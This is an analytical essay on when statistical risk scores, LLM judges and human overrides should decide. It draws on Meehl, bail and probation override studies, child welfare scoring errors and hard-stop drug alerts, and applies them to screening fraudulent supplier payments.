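The last term does not depend on the prediction, and the one before it is zero only if *p* = *q*ₓ. The best prediction is therefore the rate of fraud in the group, which is a statistic. A different penalty may change the best prediction, but that prediction still depends only on the penalty and *q*ₓ. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that how predictions are scored determines the best way to make them.

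The same algebra shows how much inconsistency increases the penalty. If 30% of a group is unauthorized, a formula that always predicts 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.21. An employee who says 0.1 for a random half of the group and 0.5 for the other half is right on average, but her penalty is 0.25. If she instead chooses between those two guesses using something the records leave out, and 10% of the first half and 50% of the second half really are unauthorized, her penalty falls to 0.17, which is lower than the formula's.

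Recht's derivation excludes this possibility by requiring one prediction for each set of data, so it cannot explain why the formula also won or tied in most studies where the experts had more data. That was an empirical finding about experts, and the studies could have found the opposite. Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice a rare and decisive fact, such as a broken leg that will keep a regular filmgoer at home, but he replied that researchers can count how often clinicians are right when they think they have noticed one.

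The derivation also assumes that the true rates are known, whereas a real formula has to estimate them from past cases. Recht mentions missing data, uninformative features and populations that change faster than anyone updates the rule. His argument proves that some statistical rule is at least as good as any expert who has the same data, but the classifier the company bought could still be worse than its employees.

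In *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015) found 31 studies with 46 comparisons between doctors' judgment and statistical rules for diagnosing conditions such as blood clots and fractures. The rules were rarely better. In 36 comparisons, both methods missed a similar share of diagnoses, and in nine of those the rule also gave fewer false alarms. In eight comparisons the rule missed more, and fewer false alarms made up for this in only two. The studies had many weaknesses, but the most common one probably favored the rules.

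Sanders and colleagues attribute most of the differences between rules and doctors' judgment to thresholds. In one study of 8,138 emergency patients, a rule for clots in the lungs caught 96% of cases but correctly cleared 25% of the patients without a clot. Doctors' estimates caught 71% and cleared 69%. Which is better depends on how many unnecessary scans a hospital would accept to find one more clot.

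Doctors who examine a patient may also notice things that a rule leaves out, and they get quick feedback on many of their problems. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, a notebook page begun in 2004, reports difficulty reconciling Meehl's results with experiments in which people judge well by simple rules of thumb under natural conditions. It suggests, among other things, that the comparisons with formulas may not reproduce clinicians' normal working conditions.

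Recht's argument also applies only when people evaluate predictions by an average, so it does not cover a guarantee such as never paying an unregistered account.

### Where an LLM judge belongs

Meehl compared two ways of weighing the same evidence. A registry lookup supplies evidence that either a formula or an employee could weigh, so the studies do not show that a hard check beats a classifier. But they give the company a reason to prefer a classifier trained on the outcomes of past payments over a manager's judgment about whether the emails seem odd. That reason assumes that new frauds resemble old ones, and fraudsters may change their methods to get past the classifier, which none of the parolees or patients in these studies was doing with the formula.

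An LLM judge should not be classed with the formulas just because it is a machine. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (*Science*, 1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl required an actuarial method to be automatic and also to rest on empirically established relations between the data and the outcome. They noted that a computer can meet the first requirement without the second, because a programmer can automate clinical judgment by making the computer interpret a test answer as a clinician would.

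An LLM judge belongs in this category if nobody has compared its verdicts with outcomes. Nobody specified how it weighs the request and the emails, and it has learned a lot about what people write about suspicious invoices but not which of this company's invoices were fraudulent. It may also be less consistent than a formula, since Weng and colleagues found that equivalent instructions can produce different verdicts. The judge could still be accurate, and it may well weigh evidence better than the psychiatrists in Illinois did, but the research comparing formulas with experts is not evidence that it does.

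Reliability statistics alone do not establish how accurate a judge is. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a standard coefficient of internal consistency, which measures how strongly verdicts on different test items correlate. The coefficient was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. It mostly reflected the items, so it provided little information about the judge.

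Agreement between judges can mislead too. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports 95% agreement on yes-or-no verdicts about one set of forecasts, but a Cohen's kappa of only 0.538. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judges achieved. The two figures imply chance agreement of about 89%, which is so high because nearly all the correct answers were no. Even the agreement beyond chance could come from a shared bias.

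Comparing a judge with human annotators is more informative, but it often tests one opinion against another, as Goldberg's study did. An annotator who reads a convincing forged invoice may label it safe, and a judge that makes the same mistake is then scored as correct.

To make the judge's verdicts actuarial, the company has to record them and find out which payment requests were unauthorized. If 300 of 1,000 requests that the judge rated "high risk" were unauthorized, then "high risk" means about a 30% chance that a request is unauthorized, whatever reasons the judge gave. But the company learns little about the requests it blocks. The Pennsylvania study had the same problem, because nobody could observe how prisoners who were refused parole would have behaved if released. The company can learn more by phoning the suppliers named in a random sample of blocked requests.

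Einhorn's study suggests that the judge could also answer narrow questions about each email, such as whether the sender asks for secrecy or presses for payment the same day, and a formula fitted to past payments could weigh the answers. JevAct's model already answers such questions, but its gate applies a fixed threshold to the answers and has no weights learned from outcomes. Dawes and colleagues recommend putting even an interviewer's liking for an applicant into a formula to test whether it predicts anything. If the judge's answers to a question predict nothing, the formula will give them almost no weight, and the company can drop the question.

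## What happens when people override a score

Most organizations that use a formula also let their staff override it, because every formula leaves something out. Researchers have measured the results of overrides by clinicians, bail judges, probation officers and child welfare screeners. In most of these groups, overrides made predictions worse, though some people and some kinds of override did better.

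### The broken leg

The standard argument for overrides is Meehl's broken-leg example. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the movies on Friday night, but he breaks his leg that morning. Anyone who hears about it should predict that he will stay home, however good the formula's record is. A broken-leg case is one in which a rare fact that the formula does not use gives clear reason to reject its prediction.

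The formula's designers can't easily fix the problem, because a few hundred past Fridays may not include a single broken leg. A person doesn't need that data to know that a cast makes an evening out unlikely. Similarly, an employee in the finance department might know that a supplier went out of business in the spring, and therefore that an invoice for work it supposedly did last week can't be genuine, even if the classifier gives the invoice a low risk score.

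But someone who is allowed to override a prediction for a broken leg might also override it for reasons that only seem as decisive. They might predict that the professor will stay home because he looked tired at lunch, when he has probably gone to the movies tired before and those evenings are already part of the 90%. The broken leg example shows that some overrides are right, but not that people can tell which ones.

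### How often an override has to be right

Suppose the classifier gives a plain yes or no on whether a payment is unauthorized. When an employee reverses its answer, either she is right or the classifier is. If she overrides *n* predictions and is right in a share *q* of them, the classifier would have made *qn* errors on those cases, and she makes (1 − *q*)*n*. She reduces the number of errors only if

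(1 − *q*)*n* < *qn*, or *q* > 1/2.

The more accurate the classifier is, the harder this condition is to meet. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, an employee who overrides cases at random will be right 10% of the time. To break even, she has to find cases in which the classifier is wrong half the time, five times as often as usual. The odds that a prediction is right start at 9 to 1, so to justify an override, whatever she has noticed must be more than nine times as likely when the prediction is wrong as when it is right. A broken leg easily meets this standard, unlike a tired face. The same condition applies if the company lets an LLM judge overrule the classifier.

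Counting errors is enough only if both kinds cost the same. Let *L* be the loss from paying an unauthorized invoice and *D* the cost of delaying a legitimate one. Releasing a blocked payment saves *D* if the employee is right and costs *L* if she is wrong, so it is worthwhile on average only if

*q* > *L*/(*L* + *D*).

Stopping a payment that the classifier would allow saves *L* if she is right and costs *D* if she is wrong, so it requires only

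*q* > *D*/(*L* + *D*).

If a bad payment loses $9,500 and delaying a good one costs $500, a reviewer must be right more than 95% of the time to save money by releasing payments, but only more than 5% of the time to save money by stopping them. If she releases ten payments and six are good, she saves $3,000 in delay costs but loses $38,000 on the other four. If she stops ten and only one is bad, she saves $9,500 and loses $4,500 by delaying the other nine.

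This also means that an employee can have a high success rate without adding any information to the score. A company that sets its threshold according to these costs will block every payment with at least a 5% chance of being unauthorized. If she released payments at random from those just above the threshold, almost 95% of them would be authorized. Her overrides add information only if the payments she releases are authorized more often than their scores imply.

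### Clinicians who had the formula's answer

Goldberg's rule for telling psychotic from neurotic patients did better than his judges. He also gave the judges the rule's answers, which they were free to use or ignore. According to Dawes, Faust and Meehl's 1989 review, the judges improved a little, but each would have done better by always following the rule.

Leli and Filskov found much the same when they studied how well progressive brain dysfunction could be diagnosed from intelligence tests. Their formula was right in 83% of new cases. Clinicians who had its results as well as the tests did better than those who had only the tests, but the best group was right in only 75% of cases.

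If these clinicians overrode 20% of the formula's conclusions, the break-even condition and the 8-point drop in accuracy imply that about 30% of their overrides were right. Random overrides would have been right only 17% of the time, because the formula was wrong that often. On these assumptions, the clinicians had some ability to spot the formula's mistakes but made the results worse by overriding it too often. Dawes and his co-authors thought that clinicians might gain an advantage by overriding more sparingly, but noted that nobody had tested this properly.

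### Bail judges

Bail hearings offer a much larger test. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. A points system rated each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended jail for those with the highest score for new arrests, about 16% of the total. Judges could override it for any reason, and they released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. By law, judges could consider only the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest before trial, so the researchers could evaluate their decisions and the algorithm's by the same outcome.

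A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient, even if she agrees with it about who is riskier. To separate leniency from disagreement about risk, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores instead.

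Nobody can observe this directly, because the judge jailed some of those defendants. The researchers relied on the court's rotating shifts, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so that all of them faced similar defendants. For the defendants at or below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among those the judge released. They then extended a line through the points to a release rate of 100%. The value there is an estimate of the misconduct that would occur if everyone at or below that score went free, which is what the algorithm would have done. Repeating this at different scores gave the algorithm's misconduct rate *A*(*R*) for each release rate *R*. The effect of a judge's discretion is then

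Δ = *M* − *A*(*R*),

where *M* is the misconduct rate among the defendants the judge released. A positive Δ means that the judge did worse than the algorithm.

When judges overrode the algorithm, about 90% of them did worse than it would have. An estimated 69% (standard error 14 percentage points) did worse than if they had randomly chosen the same number of defendants to release. On average, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have.

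These results depend heavily on the extended line. Without it, assuming the best or the worst about every jailed defendant, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line did not have to extend far. Extending it only to the most lenient judge's release rate, and assuming the best or the worst beyond that, still put the share at 87% or more.

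The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it no less often than their colleagues did, and they did not differ in years of experience or politics. Former police officers were less likely to be among them. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict the decisions of the more and less accurate judges from the data the algorithm used. The two sets of predicted decisions would have led to nearly identical misconduct rates, slightly higher than the algorithm's. The more accurate judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, and the other judges' were worse. The two groups therefore probably differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have.

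Some of this information was in the report that judges read before each hearing. The less accurate judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were also more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which predicted misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the more accurate ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

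The less accurate judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or other serious violent felony while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The more accurate judges' release rate hardly changed.

A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise, so performance was not just luck. In principle, the finance department could use employees' records to decide who may override the classifier, but it would need many cases per employee. The judges in the study averaged about 600 each, and the researchers still considered most of the individual estimates too imprecise to rely on.

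### Probation officers

When probation officers override a score, they nearly always raise the risk level, whereas the bail judges overrode the algorithm in both directions. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. Officers scored each person on 15 items, and the total determined which of four risk levels, from low to high, the person was assigned. The officers then changed the level for 27,480 people, or 10.6%.

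Slightly more than half of these changes were policy overrides, which federal rules permitted for certain groups, mainly people convicted of sex offenses. The rest were discretionary, and officers had to justify them in writing. Both kinds needed a supervisor's approval.

The researchers measured accuracy with the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest within two years had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person without one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

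| Kind of override | People | AUC of original levels | AUC after override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sex offense | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The fall to 0.51 is weak evidence about the officers' judgment, because they moved 93% of the people in that row to the highest level, and a level that nearly everyone shares can't distinguish between them. The discretionary overrides are a better test of that judgment, and their AUC also fell, though by less.

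Overrides are worth having only if the people officers pick out are riskier than others with the same score. An officer might argue that missing a dangerous person does more harm than supervising a harmless one too closely. The break-even condition allows for this, and it could justify many upward overrides that turn out to be unnecessary. But an agency that wants to be more cautious can lower the cutoffs for everyone and keep its ranking.

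People whose risk level officers changed were not noticeably riskier than similar people whose level officers left alone. Among those whose level was changed, 7.0% of people originally rated low, 18.7% of those rated low/moderate and 27.9% of those rated moderate had a new arrest. Cohen and colleagues' regression implies rates of about 6%, 18% and 29% for similar people whose level stayed the same. Of the people whom officers moved to the high level, 16.9% had a new arrest, compared with roughly 39% of similar people whom the score had put there. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, by Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, had found the same pattern in an earlier sample of 58,524 assessments.

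Closer supervision might have prevented some arrests, making the officers' changes to the risk levels look less accurate than they were. Cohen and Lowenkamp's team doubt this because the overall arrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. That argument is weak, since both figures cover the same people and would be equal whether or not supervision prevented arrests. Still, supervision could explain the results only if it had offset the extra risk almost exactly at each of the three levels.

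The officers' written reasons suggest a simpler explanation. More than half of the reasons for discretionary overrides were things the score already measured, such as drug problems, criminal history and unemployment. An officer who raises a person's level because of a drug problem counts the same evidence twice. Other reasons, such as electronic monitoring or unpaid fines, had more to do with the officer's workload than with the person's risk.

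Canadian studies found similar results. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) analyzed the records of 40,539 people in Ontario. Officers overrode the risk level in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides raised it. The adjusted levels generally predicted new offenses less well than the original ones. The paper gives an example of a sensible override that is similar to the broken-leg case, in which a person with a high score is physically incapacitated. That override would lower the risk level, which officers rarely did. *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) found that officers' adjustments drew on characteristics unrelated to risk.

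But excessive caution can't be the whole explanation. Cohen and Lowenkamp's team describe a study by Guay and Parent in which Canadian officers lowered the risk level for 144 people and raised it for 93, and accuracy also fell. In another study, of 11,008 young people in Ohio, accuracy fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

Banning overrides might only make them harder to see. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services. In Virginia, officers can override a recommendation openly by giving the court a written reason. Many officers also described influencing the score through how they filled in its inputs, which may leave no record. One input was whether the defendant worked at least 20 hours a week. An officer said he didn't care whether the job was on the tax books, because he thought the question was meant to measure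 how structured the person's time was. He may be right, but if other officers interpret the question differently, the same score means different things depending on who filled in the inputs.

### When the score itself was wrong

The best evidence in favor of overrides comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving its child welfare hotline screeners a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records. Screeners decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. If a child's predicted risk of removal from the home was 18 or higher, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

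The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for families who had records, so some of the scores shown to screeners had been wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

The screeners caught many of the errors, especially when the score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group and 15% of those in the second. Screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all families with the supervisor-approval flag for investigation, and 57% of those who had the flag by mistake.

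Among families whose correct score called for the flag, the share the screeners sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71% after the county introduced the score. This suggests that the screeners did not simply ignore the score and rely on the records, in which case they would have had no score errors to catch.

The screeners could do this because they had heard the call and could open the same records that the software had misread. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that an explanation of the score might have helped the screeners notice the fault, or might have discouraged them from opening the records at all. In the finance department, an employee who sees only an LLM judge's summary of the emails would have no comparable way to tell if the judge had misread one.

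This result is consistent with the bail study because the screeners corrected scores that rested on false inputs, while most of the bail judges disagreed with scores that were working as intended. De-Arteaga and her co-authors did not test whether the screeners' other overrides improved on correctly calculated scores. A program that compared the score's inputs with the records could also have found these errors, and a heavy workload would not have caused it to miss any.

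### What the successful overrides had in common

The Static-99 estimates the risk of a new sexual offense from historical facts, such as past convictions. *Utilization and Implications of the Static-99 in Practice* (2012) reports that clinicians adjusted its rating in 30 cases, a small sample, and that the adjusted ratings predicted less accurately than the original ones. In Canada, Hanson, Harris, Scott and Helmus found in 2007 that officers often disagreed about when to override the score and that their overrides slightly reduced its accuracy. But accuracy improved when officers based an override on the risk factors in another tested instrument.

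Hanson, Helmus and Harris (2015), in *Assessing the risk and needs of supervised sexual offenders*, followed 768 men for an average of seven years and found a similar contrast. Professional overrides did not improve the Static-99's accuracy, but scores on STABLE-2007, which covers psychological traits that officers assess, did improve it in cases with complete data. *Obtaining More Precise Risk Estimates from Static-99R STABLE-2007 Combinations*, from ATSA, a professional association for the treatment of sexual abuse, explains that users now combine the two scores by fixed rules, so the formula includes the useful part of the officers' discretion.

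The child welfare screeners and these officers both had specific information that the score lacked, and another person could have checked it. The more accurate bail judges may have had such information too, since a history of mental illness or drug treatment is usually on record. This is less certain, because the survey asked the judges what they generally considered, not why they overrode the algorithm in particular cases.

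To justify an override, a checkable fact must also be strong evidence about the outcome, as a broken leg is. Someone has to know that it is, either from general experience, as with the leg, or from past cases, as with STABLE-2007. An out-of-state address is checkable and the bail algorithm didn't use it, but the less accurate judges gave it too much weight.

Suppose the classifier gives a blocked payment a 50% chance of being legitimate, and the costs are the same as before, so the employee needs odds of more than 19 to 1 to release it. She phones the supplier on the number the company has on file. If the supplier would confirm a genuine invoice 99% of the time and mistakenly confirm a forged one 1% of the time, a confirmation raises the odds to 99 to 1. If she instead relies on her impression that the email sounds like the supplier, and this impression is twice as likely with a genuine email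 as with a forged one, the odds rise only to 2 to 1. They may be even lower, because the classifier's score was already based on the email.

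## Whether a failed check should be final

The employee who phoned the supplier was overruling a classifier. Overruling a hard check is riskier, because the company's guarantee depends on it. The argument against clearance, in which a low risk score releases a request that failed the check, has four premises:

1. The check is sound for some property, so no request that lacks the property can pass.
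2. Letting through a request that lacks the property is unacceptable, whatever else is true.
3. The score contains no information about the property that the check misses.
4. The party under oversight can influence the score but not the check.

If all four premises are true, a good score should never override a failed check. The last two would be unnecessary if a failure always proved that the property was missing. But a sound check can also fail requests that have the property, so someone might hope to use the score to identify them.

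### What a failure proves

A sound check can raise any number of false alarms. In the running example, 500 of the 580 requests that fail the check are legitimate. Only about 14% of failed requests are unauthorized, so a failed check seems a poor basis for a final decision.

It is also hard to find one property that makes both of the first two premises true. If the property is "the registry lists this account", a failed lookup proves that the property is missing, but paying can still be acceptable because the supplier may have changed banks. If the property is "the supplier controls this account", paying when it is missing is much harder to excuse, but a failed lookup doesn't prove that it is missing.

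The best reply is that the company can commit to the narrower property, that it pays only listed accounts. Nobody in the finance department can observe who controls a bank account, and the registry is the nearest record they have. An auditor can confirm that every payment went to a listed account. If a caller claiming to be the chief executive pressures a manager to pay an unlisted one, she can truthfully say that she has no way to do it. The company loses both advantages if it makes exceptions for requests that look all right. This reply is convincing for most invoices, because waiting a few days for payment usually does a supplier little harm, but it is much weaker where waiting is dangerous.

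### A drug alert that was almost final

In 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began a randomized trial of a hard-stop alert, which blocks an order until the prescriber takes a further step. The alert was for orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered the two drugs together, but some kept prescribing the combination.

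*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a study that assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to this usual practice or to the new alert. The alert blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past it by calling the pharmacy or by entering one specific reason, preventing a type of pneumonia. They gave that reason for only seven alerts.

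The alert changed what clinicians did. After 57% of its 194 appearances, they did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of the 148 times it would have appeared in the control group. But four patients got treatment they needed late or not at all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, two waited one day and three days for warfarin, and a critically ill patient did not receive the antibiotic as a preventive.

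The university's ethics board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold such a promising alert from the control group. It later stopped the trial because of the harm the alert might do. The researchers had planned a seven-month trial, which ended after six months, according to Penn Medicine.

It is unclear whether the alert did more harm than good. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and nobody had counted the bleeds that the alert prevented. Still, four is a lot out of the 52 patients whose orders triggered the alert. The trial's measure of success can also miss this harm, because it would count a case where a doctor gave up on a drug the patient needed as a success.

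The trial is a good objection to the premise that a violation is always unacceptable. Some patients need both drugs, and the people who wrote the alert knew this, since they made an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic. They made no such exception for warfarin, and two of the four patients were waiting for warfarin. HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good* quotes Strom as saying that hard alerts "should be used extremely judiciously". The premise is close to true in his example of a suitable case, a prescription of isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman.

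When a check fails, a company can usually hold a payment safely until the next day, but withholding a drug may harm a patient as much as giving it would.

### What a low score adds

The score adds nothing about whether the registry lists the account, but it is evidence about who controls the account, because a genuine change of bank may look different from a fraud. Control is the property the company cares about most, and for that property the premise that the score has no information the check misses is false. Without the score, the odds that a failed request is legitimate are 500 to 80, or 6.25 to 1. Legitimate requests score low 99% of the time and unauthorized ones 10% of the time, so a low score multiplies the odds by 9.9, to about 62 to 1, and the chance that the request is unauthorized falls from 14% to 1.6%.

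This evidence lasts only until thieves adapt. If they make all 80 unauthorized requests score low, the chance returns to 14%. The premise is then true, because the thieves have removed the information the score used to contain.

The company could train a score that doesn't depend on anything the thief writes, using only the supplier's payment history and the bank's record of when the account was opened. Such a score would be much harder to manipulate, and it is the best candidate for clearing a failed check. But if a recorded fact is decisive, such as the bank's confirmation that the account is in the supplier's name, the company can write a second hard check for it and know exactly which requests it will release. Without a decisive fact, the company would still be relying on a guess to release requests.

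Thieves can also influence checks, for example by getting a registry entry changed so that a bad request passes. This is a reason to protect the registry, but it doesn't justify trusting a low risk score when a request has failed a check.

Finality may also tempt honest people to tamper with the records. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarizes Yale researchers' review of 32 articles. In one study, the investigators suspected that users were entering incorrect data to stay below the threshold that triggered a hard stop. In another, users avoided a template for clinical notes because it contained hard stops. A clerk facing an angry supplier, with no proper way to pay, might similarly add the new account to the registry without verifying it, and every later payment to that account would pass the check. A company that makes failures final therefore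 has to give its staff a legitimate way to correct the records.

### What clearance costs

Suppose a wrongful block costs $20, mostly in staff time. Clearing the failed requests that score low rescues 495 legitimate ones, which saves $9,900, and releases 8 unauthorized ones. If *L* is the average loss from a wrongful payment, clearance pays only when

8*L* < 495 × $20, or *L* < about $1,240.

A company whose typical invoice is $5,000 would lose $40,000 to save $9,900.

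Clearance saves money on average if a wrongful payment costs less than about 62 times as much as a wrongful block, because about 62 legitimate requests are cleared for every fraudulent one. In the previous section, a wrongful payment cost $9,500 and a wrongful block cost $500 in delay, a ratio of 19. At those costs, clearance would save $247,500 in delays and lose $76,000 to fraud, so comparing average costs does not always favor making a failed check final.

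Those savings depend on thieves not adapting. If they do adapt and clearance releases all 80 unauthorized requests, the break-even loss falls from $1,240 to about $124, and at the higher costs the company goes from saving $171,500 to losing $512,500. The savings also disappear if new bank details raise the classifier's score, because clearance then releases no legitimate requests.

The company loses its guarantee in all of these cases, including the profitable ones. This matters partly because *L* is an average, and a thief who knows that a low score can clear a failed check has a reason to forge a large invoice. The company could limit the damage by clearing only requests under $500 and capping the monthly total paid to unlisted accounts. Software can enforce both limits exactly, so the company would have a guarantee about how much it can lose this way, though no longer about whom it pays.

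### Fetching another fact

An employee can also phone the supplier, on the number the company already has on file, before blocking or clearing a failed request. Suppose a call costs $10 and, as before, a supplier confirms 99% of genuine invoices and mistakenly confirms 1% of forged ones. Suppose also that these mistakes are independent of the classifier's. The table compares four ways to handle the 580 failed requests, using the $20 cost of a wrongful block.

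| Treatment of failed requests | Legitimate requests blocked | Unauthorized requests paid | Total cost if *L* is $1,000 | Total cost if *L* is $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block them all | 500 | 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Pay if the score is low | 5 | 8 | $8,100 | $80,100 |
| Phone about every one, and pay if the supplier confirms | 5 | 0.8 | $6,700 | $13,900 |
| Phone only if the score is low, and pay if the supplier confirms | 10 | 0.08 | $5,310 | $6,030 |

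Phoning about every failed check lets through as many legitimate requests as clearance does, but only a tenth as many unauthorized ones. It costs less than blocking every failure if the average loss per wrongful payment is below about $5,100. Phoning only about low-scoring failures is better still, and costs less than blocking every failure until that average loss reaches nearly $60,000.

In the last row, the score determines which requests get a call, but it can't release any of them. If thieves learn to score low every time, the number of unauthorized payments rises from 0.08 to 0.8, and the cost is about the same as phoning about every failure.

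The company can also keep its guarantee that every payment goes to a listed account. When the supplier confirms the new account, the employee updates the registry, a second person approves the change, and the agent resubmits its request, which now passes the lookup. But the registry is now only as reliable as the calls used to confirm its entries. If the employee called the number printed on a fraudulent invoice, the thief might have answered and confirmed the account.

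The four premises do not count against this procedure. The call provides information the lookup lacked about who controls the account, and a thief who can write a convincing email usually can't answer the supplier's phone. For a payment that can wait, the argument therefore supports a rule that a risk score cannot override a failed check, but it does not support extending that rule to better information. The argument is less helpful in a hospital at night, when the person who has that information may be asleep.

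### When staff can dismiss the alert

A company could also let employees dismiss a failed check by clicking a button and giving a reason. Hospitals have long used drug alerts that work this way, known as soft stops. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of the alerts. Override rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

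Estimates of how often these overrides are right vary too much for an average to be useful. O'Sullivan and her co-authors found that between 3.2% and more than 90% were inappropriate, depending on the study. The reasons clinicians commonly gave, such as "Will monitor", did little to explain why they had dismissed an alert. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes an earlier analysis of several types of medication alert, in which 29% to 100% of overrides were appropriate.

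A high override rate does not show that clinicians are careless, because many alerts are irrelevant. The agency's review also reports that the share of clinically relevant alerts ranged from 8% to 83%. Where it is 8%, a doctor who dismisses every alert without reading it is right 92% of the time. Similarly, a finance employee who released all 580 failed requests would be right 86% of the time, but would pay all 80 unauthorized ones.

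Alerts that are harder to override change behavior more. The agency's review describes two randomized trials of alerts about drugs that interact with warfarin, in which a soft stop had no effect and Strom's near-hard stop had a large one. In the Yale review, hard stops did better than soft ones in three of the four studies that compared them, but none of those studies compared how many patients came to harm.

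Changing prescriptions may not be enough to help patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and found that almost all reported better prescribing, and that most of those that measured patient outcomes reported a benefit. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) included only controlled studies of drug-interaction alerts. In eight studies of 43,413 patients, the alerts modestly changed prescribing but did not significantly reduce the interactions they were meant to prevent. The odds ratio was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34), so the data are compatible with a worthwhile benefit or with some harm.

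Hospitals have had more success making the alerts themselves more accurate. Alerts that took account of a patient's laboratory results and other conditions were more often relevant. In one comparison on the same patients, a system that used each patient's record produced 93% fewer alerts than its competitor and was substantially more accurate. The finance department could similarly ask suppliers to register a new account before they send an invoice that names it. If this halved the 500 legitimate failures, blocking every failed request would cost $5,000 instead of $10,000, and the guarantee would be just as strong.

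### Breaking the glass

Some rules need an exception that works immediately. For example, a hospital may restrict who can open a patient's record, but an unconscious patient can't give permission. "Break-the-glass" access lets a clinician override the restriction in an emergency. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* lists the usual conditions: the clinician must give a justification, the system logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it afterward.

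The log is useful only if it identifies a person. If several people share a password, an investigator may not be able to tell who opened the record. According to guidance from HHS, the US health department, federal rules require both an emergency access procedure and a unique identifier for every user, though the guidance's examples of emergencies are mainly power failures and lost internet connections.

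Australia's national health record system, My Health Record, lets patients restrict access with a code. A provider may override the code if it reasonably believes that this is necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat to someone, and that getting the patient's consent is unreasonable or impracticable. It may also do so for a serious threat to public health or safety. Each override automatically notifies the agency that runs the system, which can demand an explanation. Providers used the override 6,557 times in 2022, a small number for a system with more than 23 million records.

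The later review is the weak point. OAIC's *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system*, a 2024 report by Australia's privacy regulator, describes a survey of 300 clinics and pharmacies that had all used emergency access in 2022. Even so, 65% of those that answered the question said they had not used it that year. Fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. Nearly half of those with a policy of recording each emergency access did not keep such records.

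Providers also used the function outside emergencies. PortSwigger's *Audit finds centralized database puts patient privacy at risk* reports that monthly uses rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, and that the national auditor found only 8.2% were as intended. Much of the rest may have been harmless. In the regulator's survey, only 5% of respondents gave no lawful reason, and many said the patient had consented, which can make access lawful but isn't what the emergency function is for.

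An exception can also become the normal way to work. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined a hospital's access logs and concluded that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had authorized themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records. Reviewers could not realistically question people about that many records, so the threat of review would deter few staff.

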